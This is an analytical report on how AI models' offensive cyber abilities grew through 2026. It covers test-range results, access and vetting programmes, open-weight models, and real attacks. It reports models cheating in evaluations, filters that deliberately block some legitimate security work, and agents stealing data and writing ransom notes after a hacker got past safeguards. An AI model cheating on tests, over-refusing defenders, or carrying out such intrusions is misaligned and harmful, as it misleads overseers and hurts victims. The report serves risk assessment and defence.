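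AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so even a model capable of finishing the attack would have run out at the 10 million used to compare generations.

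More computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Hacking is much better suited to repeated attempts, because an agent can run an exploit and see whether it works. In the university contest, beginners who kept giving a chatbot the same puzzle had little success, but their chatbot could not test its answers and learn from the failures.

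### The first complete attacks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems still could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the report listed agents issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of their progress and failing to recover from simple errors. Singer and colleagues had seen much the same problems in early 2025.

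In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, as many as the best single run in the earlier study. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts. Later that month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10.

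| Model | Token limit | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | Not published | 6 of 10 |

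Ten attempts can show that a model is able to complete the attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. Three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two with a rate of about 3% to 56%, so the April and early May results don't show which model was better. Even the rise from three successes to six could be chance, since a difference at least this large would occur more than a third of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good.

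The Cooling Tower results are better evidence that the newer version had improved. It completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version and GPT-5.5 had both failed to finish it. Those two got stuck on the ordinary IT systems rather than the industrial equipment, so their failures don't show much about whether they could attack the equipment.

According to Epoch AI, people disagreed that spring about how far ahead Mythos Preview was because some of the first tests used an early version about as good as GPT-5.5, while the companies in Anthropic's access programme had a stronger one. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber tests, the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index includes AISI's ranges, so it does not independently confirm the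 results from those ranges.

Agents also completed some attacks but were unreliable on Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, where the right next move depends on what has happened so far. Irregular observed that models often did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put those tasks in order or fix their own errors. In results that Epoch AI collected, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

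A 30% success rate can be useful to a beginner, because three independent attempts give about a 66% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7³). Retrying works on a test range, where a failed attempt has no consequences and the evaluator can reset the network. In a company with working alarms, defenders might notice the first failure and close the route before the second attempt.

Another reason for doubt is that models cheated in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations, according to its summary of a July study. A shortcut that exists only in a test could make a model look more capable than it is. The summary doesn't give a cheating rate for The Last Ones, so it doesn't justify dismissing the completed attacks. Still, a score alone is weaker evidence than a record of how the agent reached the end.

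### Expert-level puzzles

Agents also improved at the separate skills that an attack combines. On AISI's expert-level CTFs, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts in the April report. A comparison published with the GPT-5.5 results put the leading models close together:

| Model | Success on expert-level tasks |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
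| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The difference between the top two was within the margin of error. According to The Decoder, the advanced tasks included reverse-engineering programs, building exploits for several kinds of memory flaw, attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. Two security companies helped AISI build these advanced tasks. GPT-5.5 also solved 99% of practitioner-level tasks.

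These scores are much higher than the same models' rates of completing a whole network, partly because a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long attack, even though an agent can retry some steps.

### How fast the time horizon grew

AISI estimated time horizons from its shorter tasks rather than the ranges. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised that estimate to every 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, at an 80% success rate.

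A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, which is 2.8-fold for eight months and 5.9-fold for 4.7 months. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, two years of growth would lead to a horizon of about 2 hours at the slower rate and 9 hours at the faster one.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, made a separate estimate using 291 tasks and help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the group's estimated doubling time as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering measurements by METR, a research non-profit that developed the time-horizon method.

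| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The three groups agree that the length of tasks models could complete was recently doubling every four to six months. They agree less on the length itself. Lyptus estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of about three hours with a 50% success rate when given 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

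Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, described a June 2025 study, an earlier version of the Lyptus work, in which the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. That study gave models a single attempt and used different human time estimates, so its result can't be compared directly with the later three-hour horizon. Treating the increase from six minutes to three hours as growth over less than a year would imply a doubling time of under two and a half months, far shorter than the roughly five months Peters had estimated.

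AISI's own trend doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving any one out still gives an estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A more serious problem is that the tasks are too easy for the newest models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the standard limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

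AISI's longest task was 12 hours long, and without a token limit the models' success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were clearly above the earlier trend, but AISI could not tell how far above, or whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

Keeping the token limit fixed makes models comparable but understates what a user could get from them. In AISI's later analysis, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained the most, so the fitted trend for the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. An increase of that size would shorten a four-month doubling time, for example, to two and a half months. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time therefore applies to models at a particular token limit.

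### The six activities, and where agents got stuck

By the spring of 2026, agents could gather information about a small network without a person directing the search. Reconnaissance was the first milestone of The Last Ones, and several models got well past it. But agents were less dependable when the target was harder to spot. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which describes a set of simulated networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reports that agents missed hidden parts of a system that an attacker could have used, and that results varied greatly between runs.

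The agents could also choose a weakness and build an exploit for it. RAND's agents did both on prompts that gave them no security advice, and the expert-level CTFs required some difficult exploits. Choosing is still easier when the agent knows that a flaw exists. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes tests by the security company XBOW in which Mythos Preview was excellent at several kinds of flaw detection but only fair at judging which threats mattered to a system. XBOW summed up the problem as "technically right, practically wrong" and rated the model's judgement of whether commands were safe as mediocre.

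Agents improved most at moving further into a network after breaking in. At the end of 2025, they rarely managed this unless experts had built software to carry out the steps, but by spring 2026 two models could sometimes cross an entire company network. Most attempts still ended at this stage. *AgentCyberRange* also found that agents struggled with long chains of actions after the first break-in. Open-weight models that AISI later tried on The Last Ones stalled partway too, and AISI points out that the step where a model stops doesn't show why it stopped. The model may lack the technical skill for that step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

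Verification improved where the computer returned a clear result. An agent could see whether a password opened a shared drive and try again if it didn't. The tests had definite end points, so they show less about whether an agent would notice a false success in a messy real system. Neither RAND's challenges nor AISI's ranges required a report that a client could use, and reporting remained the least tested of the six.

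None of these activities includes avoiding detection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In *AgentCyberRange*, agents sometimes got past a machine's defences by altering their attacks, but they still left warning signals.

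## Summer and autumn 2026: who can use the capable models, and at what price

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, completed The Last Ones in spring 2026. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards on, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen. A capable model helps a beginner only if they can get access to it, it doesn't refuse their requests, and they can afford to run it. Access, refusals and running costs all changed between April and December.

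### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. They could use it to search their own and open-source code for flaws, and to run penetration tests. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

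In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic and, for most members, could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet security requirements. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

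A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class model for the general public. It blocks some high-risk security requests and passes them to the older Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains. Glasswing members got the restricted version, Mythos 5. The US government then used export controls to suspend access to both models, and later allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations.

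The restricted and public versions are now even closer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview. The public model Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on *CyScenarioBench* when tested without its safeguards, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. By autumn, ordinary customers were using models with strong hacking skills, and safeguards were the main barrier to using those skills.

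### Vetted access

OpenAI had been vetting security professionals since before Fable 5 came out. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders got fewer refusals. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable.

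OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October and moved Glasswing members into the top tier.

| Access | Who can apply | Main uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Sorting vulnerabilities, analysing malware, checking fixes |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
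| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Sorting and confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Customers still need no vetting to use Anthropic's public models for reviewing code, fixing known problems or looking for flaws in their own software. An individual who wants Defense access has to show a passport or similar document and describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. The Red Team tier is much harder to get into. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a small testing firm without a recognised credential needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with offensive security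 certificates and evidence of recent client work.

These rules partly restore the skill barrier. People can now get an unrestricted Claude model to build an exploit only if they belong to an organisation that can prove it already has the skill. That keeps out unskilled criminals, but also honest students who want to become penetration testers.

OpenAI loosens its restrictions as models age. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red approval for the same treatment on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model, requires separate approval in addition to Red. Neither company's approval permits anyone to attack a system without its owner's consent.

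### What refusals and monitoring can do

A tester with a client's permission and a thief without it may ask for the same exploit in the same words. When they do, a filter that reads only the request has to block both or allow both, because the request doesn't show whether the client agreed.

Anthropic blocks some uses, such as extortion, for everyone. It blocks exploit development by default but allows it for vetted users. A company that vets users learns who they are but learns less about what they will do with the model's answers, so both companies also limit what approved users may do, and Anthropic by default keeps records of their activity to look for misuse.

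A filter can also use the rest of the conversation, but it will make mistakes, and honest users outnumber attackers. In a hypothetical example, 980 defenders and 20 attackers ask for help with an exploit, and a filter blocks 90% of the attackers and 5% of the defenders. That is 18 attackers and 49 defenders, so nearly three-quarters of the people blocked are defenders. A stricter filter would block the last two attackers, but also even more defenders.

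On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that gave up some precision. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be routed away from the model.

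Monitoring can catch what a filter misses, because a series of requests may reveal a purpose that none of them shows alone. The company can then ban the account, but by then the attacker may already have a working exploit.

Safeguards probably hinder beginners more than experts. Half of the AI users in RAND's trial had a request refused, and in the university contest nearly all the safety blocks occurred in novices' conversations. An expert can do a refused step by hand and use the model for the rest, but a beginner may be unable to continue. A safeguard that blocks only the exploit could therefore stop many novices, even if it only slows professionals.

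Another approach is to give people the model's results without the model. Since August, some of Anthropic's business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. An attacker who got hold of the list of flaws would still find it useful, but would have to write the exploits.

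### How far open-weight models trail

None of these controls works well on an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded it, its developer can't monitor them, ban them or take the model back, and anyone with the weights can remove its trained refusals. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open-weight models.

In July, AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, matched each open-weight model with a closed model that had similar results, and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. On the cyber ranges it was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models released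 from January to September 2025.

The estimate for ranges is weaker than the one for tasks because AISI had fewer ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was only five months behind on the tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber work. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, separately puts the lag of the later GLM-5.3 at the upper end of what AISI estimated. The lag may have shortened less than AISI's figures suggest.

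A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind can complete tasks about 55% as long as the leading models can, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long. AISI also cautioned that its July result did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

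### Cheap runs and equal ability

Open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. AISI calculated what a range run of 100 million tokens would cost at each developer's advertised prices:

| Model | Price of a run | Progress on The Last Ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | About $85 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Opus 4.5 | About $85 | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | Stalled around step 11 |
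| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Less far than Sonnet 4.5 |

A DeepSeek run cost about a seventieth as much as an Opus run but made less progress. Each price covers a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the attack succeeds, so cost per success is a better basis for comparison. If an $85 run succeeded 30% of the time, each success would cost about $283. A weaker model at $1.19 a run would be cheaper per success if it succeeded more than about 0.4% of the time. But if it always got stuck at the same step, repeating the run would never complete the attack.

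Cheaper models do save money on easier tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 $6.12. These averages exclude tasks the cheaper model sometimes failed, so they apply to attackers who go after easy targets, as many do, but not to those who need to get into a particular company.

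"Open" models are also harder for a beginner to run privately than the word suggests. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most beginners would have to pay a company to host the model, and that company could monitor them. A well-funded criminal group could avoid monitoring by running the model on its own machines.

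### Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that it was the strongest open-weight model they had tested but well behind the leading American ones:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ExploitBench* score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
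| *ExploitBench* flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The second row matters most for exploit development. Kimi K3's 32% came entirely from intermediate steps.

Kimi K3 did better at attacking a network. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight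 model to solve a *CyScenarioBench* challenge, though it solved none of Irregular's harder vulnerability research tasks.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards turned off, to measure the most they could do. That is the right way to compare capability, but unvetted customers can't buy those models without safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. A beginner with bad intentions might have got more out of Kimi K3 than out of a stronger American model that refused to help.

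### Removing cyberattack material from training

In October, Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to attackers before releasing the weights. It had noticed that the model got better at exploiting flaws with more training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot removed this material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

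It then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. Each model had three attempts at exploiting recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with defences on, and received the source code and a short hint. The scores in Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, are:

| Model | Flaws exploited |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
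| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but this reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The released model could still exploit four in five of the flaws. A beginner could also have chosen another open-weight model that scored slightly higher.

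Moonshot's experiment provides a comparison that outsiders lacked in April, when Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skills to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Most of the skill remained without the security material, which partly supports Anthropic's explanation. However, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on an existing model that had presumably already been trained on a great deal of security material, and Moonshot's filters may also have missed some.

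AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that go beyond the most advanced hacking abilities already available. This limits the company to following others, but the level it considers acceptable rises whenever closed models improve.

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 had come out in June for vetted users only, so AISI concluded that the lag of open-weight models had stayed about the same while the abilities available to everyone had grown. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks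 and that a successful run cost about $42.

### Time for some defenders

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. On AISI's ranges, an open-weight model reached that level in about five months.

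Defenders' head start depended on when Anthropic gave them access. Members who joined Glasswing in April had about seven months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, and those who joined in June had about five months. Companies that had to wait for the new verification tiers in October had one month. These figures rely on results from simulated networks, and Mythos models may keep a longer lead in finding new flaws. Extra time helps only if people use it to install fixes, and Glasswing's members have found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them.

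The main argument against restricting access is that it left most defenders without the most capable models. Anthropic itself estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most 0.1% of that number. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and argues that AI companies were now helping to decide which security firms could compete. Moonshot similarly argues that open weights let people check older software that seldom gets a security review.

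I find the argument for a delay convincing for the first few months, when nobody else had a comparable model. It weakens as open-weight models catch up, because the rules then restrict honest users more than criminals.

Scanning products reduce the conflict, as do the $35 million in credits that Anthropic has offered to open-source projects, because both deliver fixes to people who can't use the model directly. They do less for a small hospital or school that runs other people's software and needs somebody to test its network.

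## August 2025 to November 2026: real attacks by people with little skill

Criminals were using language models in real break-ins by the summer of 2025, well before any model could cross a whole test network by itself. Real cases are harder to interpret than trials because they have no comparison group, and because most judgements of an attacker's skill come from an AI company, a security firm or the police, each of which sees only part of what happened.

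### What Anthropic saw in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes people and groups that the company had caught misusing Claude. According to its summary, people with few technical skills had used AI for complex operations that would once have taken years of training. This is true of some of the cases but not others:

| User | Reported use of Claude | Anthropic's view of the user's skill |
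| --- | --- | --- |
| Extortionist | Stole data from what may have been 17 or more organisations in a month | Ran a "sophisticated" operation |
| British ransomware seller | Developed ransomware and sold it on criminal forums | Apparently could not build or repair it without AI |
| North Korean IT workers | Got and kept remote programming jobs under false identities | Apparently could not write code without AI |
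| Chinese intruder | Attacked Vietnamese organisations for nine months | Expert in several kinds of system |
| Russian-speaking developer | Wrote malware disguised as ordinary applications | Knew Windows well but relied on Claude to write the code |

The extortionist's victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Running as an agent, Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks, moved between machines and copied out data. It then studied the stolen financial records to work out what each victim might pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

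That covers most of a penetration test, but the attacker was probably not a beginner. They had given Claude standing instructions that set out their preferred methods and how to prioritise targets, which would be hard to write without experience. OODAloop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that one sophisticated person could now do what might otherwise have taken a team of them. The case is therefore good evidence that AI saves skilled criminals labour, but weak evidence that it replaces their skill.

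The ransomware seller is a better example of a lowered barrier. The seller had been advertising the software since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller apparently couldn't write the encryption or fix problems without Claude, yet the software was capable. In the market Collier and Clayton described in 2022, buyers could do without technical skill because the seller provided it. This seller seems to have lacked it too. Anthropic describes the product in detail but doesn't describe any buyer using it in an attack.

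Anthropic could judge skill only from how people used its models. A competent programmer may ask for a whole program to save time, so a request doesn't reliably show what someone knew. The evidence about the North Korean workers is more convincing because they asked such basic questions. Some asked how to check whether a programming language was installed, or what a smiley meant. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with holding down a job. They were committing employment fraud rather than breaking into computers, but their case shows that people can keep a technical job for some time with very little of the skill it requires. North Korea had previously trained such workers for years, which limited how many it could deploy.

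The Chinese intruder used Claude for 12 of the 14 categories of attacker activity in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and appears to have compromised major telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam. Anthropic thought the intruder was probably gathering intelligence, and considered the methods consistent with those of Chinese state-backed groups. In November 2025, Anthropic described a more autonomous campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them, with Claude doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. A government can recruit and train experts, so neither case is much help in judging what a novice could do.

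### Mexican records and 600 firewalls

In early 2026, a hacker got past Claude's safeguards and used it to find weaknesses in Mexican government networks and automate the theft of taxpayer and voter records. Tangermann's *AI Tools Are Supercharging Hackers* reports that the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data related to 195 million taxpayers. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million figure probably counts records rather than people.

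Gambit Security, a startup that investigated the theft, thought that the attacker probably didn't belong to a known group or work for a foreign government. Researchers found that the attacker had exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. Neither finding supports Tangermann's conclusion that the barrier to entry for serious hacking "has never been lower", because a person with no affiliation can still be an expert. Exploiting 20 vulnerabilities would have been a great deal of work for one person, so the case again shows more clearly that AI saved labour than that it lowered the skill needed.

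Amazon's security researchers were more explicit about skill. They reported that hackers, or perhaps only one, had used commercially available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. A firewall controls what traffic may enter a network. The attackers took databases of login details and may have been preparing for ransomware attacks. CJ Moses, who leads security engineering and operations at Amazon, compared the operation to an assembly line that helped "less skilled workers produce at scale".

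Tangermann doesn't give Amazon's reasons for judging the attackers less skilled. The firewalls had weak security, so breaking into any one of them may not have needed much skill even before language models. The AI tools probably added the ability to attack hundreds of them.

### The South Korean banks

Break-ins at South Korean banks were first reported on 30 September 2026. By 6 October, the known victims were at least seven institutions and 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). A week later, the country's financial regulator counted 16 firms hit and about 100,000 personal records exposed, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The 16 firms included savings banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses.

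The thefts varied widely in size, so a count of institutions makes the attacks look more evenly successful than they were. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89. The data exposed at Shinhan included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

Smalley calls these the first known hacks of the financial sector by AI agents. They may be the first such attacks on a whole country's banks, but the extortionist Anthropic reported on had stolen data from a financial institution the year before.

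Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese open-source program that uses language models for penetration testing. Lee (2026) explains in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* that ARTEX can automate finding vulnerabilities and planning a route into a system. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that the attacker had mainly run ARTEX on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model.

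South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said it had become possible to hack with AI "even without specialized skills". He was describing AI in general, and the little known about this attacker doesn't clearly support him. The details come from a session CrowdStrike found, in which the attacker had asked an AI coding tool to write a security researcher's résumé describing results from the hacking. The attacker gave their age as 26 and their location as Maoming, in China's Guangdong province, and listed a degree course at a university in the same province. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that they had first entered a birth date that would have made them 19.

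CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but cautioned that the details weren't enough to definitively identify anyone. It had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). In early October, the South Korean police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. They had identified 28 internet addresses, most of them used to hide the attacker's tracks.

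In any case, age doesn't show how skilled someone is. If the résumé is genuine, the attacker was at least trying to pass as a security researcher. The same Telegram username also appeared in research into flaws in an online marketplace and in a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform, which would suggest a fair amount of practice. If the attacker made the details up, there is almost no public evidence about what they could have done without ARTEX.

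### A former penetration tester in Seoul

On 26 October, the Seoul police announced that they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal records since September 2025 from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals, private academies and businesses. The group allegedly demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 of the organisations (The Korea Times, *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses*, 2026).

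*‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026) reports that this was the first time South Korean police had caught anyone for large-scale hacking with generative AI. The headline presents the case as proof that anyone can now hack, because the main suspect had not studied information technology.

The alleged ringleader's work experience is more relevant than his degree. He is 32, studied arts and sports, and told investigators that he had learned to hack from YouTube videos and blogs. But from 2019 to 2022 he worked for a security company carrying out simulated attacks, according to 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, a Taiwanese report on the case. He had therefore been a professional penetration tester for up to about three years, which would put him near the boundary between apprentice and practitioner on AISI's scale.

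The case is better evidence of what AI adds for someone with training. The suspect allegedly began with ordinary software that scans websites for weaknesses. At the end of August 2026 he added an AI coding agent and ARTEX, then broke into 60 companies in 44 days. That leaves about 30 victims for the previous 12 months, so his rate rose 16-fold, from about 2.5 break-ins a month to about 41. The police say that attacks on this scale used to take a hacking group.

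A before-and-after comparison of one man can't rule out other explanations for the increase. He may have worked harder in those weeks or chosen easier targets. The police may also find recent break-ins more easily, because victims have not yet deleted their records of network activity. All the figures are police allegations. Still, these other factors would need to have very large effects to account for all of a 16-fold increase.

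### Criminals who only had to name a goal

The best evidence about people with almost no skill comes from criminals who used Cairn, an open-source program in which the user states a goal and language models try to achieve it. They left their Cairn control panels unprotected on the internet, so NorForge, a consultancy that specialises in isolating AI agents, could read both their requests and the results. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes NorForge's research.

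Some of the requests asked for credit cards or cryptocurrency in only two or three words, and Cairn found both. Forescout had concluded in 2025 that low-skilled attackers often couldn't ask a chatbot the right questions or guide it towards an exploit. Users of an agent like Cairn don't have to guide it, but without guidance it wastes many attempts. About 90% of the attacks failed. They cost $4.17 per target, or roughly $50 for each target hacked.

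The weaknesses Cairn found were mostly basic and easy to prevent, such as websites that let anyone upload harmful files. The criminals got into badly protected systems, which doesn't show that they could have got into well-protected ones. But at $4.17 an attempt, a 92% failure rate is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is.

NorForge saw what these people typed, which is more direct evidence of skill than most investigators have, but it is not conclusive. Experts sometimes leave servers unprotected too, and somebody had equipped Cairn with hacking tools from capture-the-flag competitions, which a complete novice might not have known about. The sample also includes only criminals careless enough to be seen, so it can't show what share of all AI-assisted attackers are beginners.

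### The objection that capability is not risk

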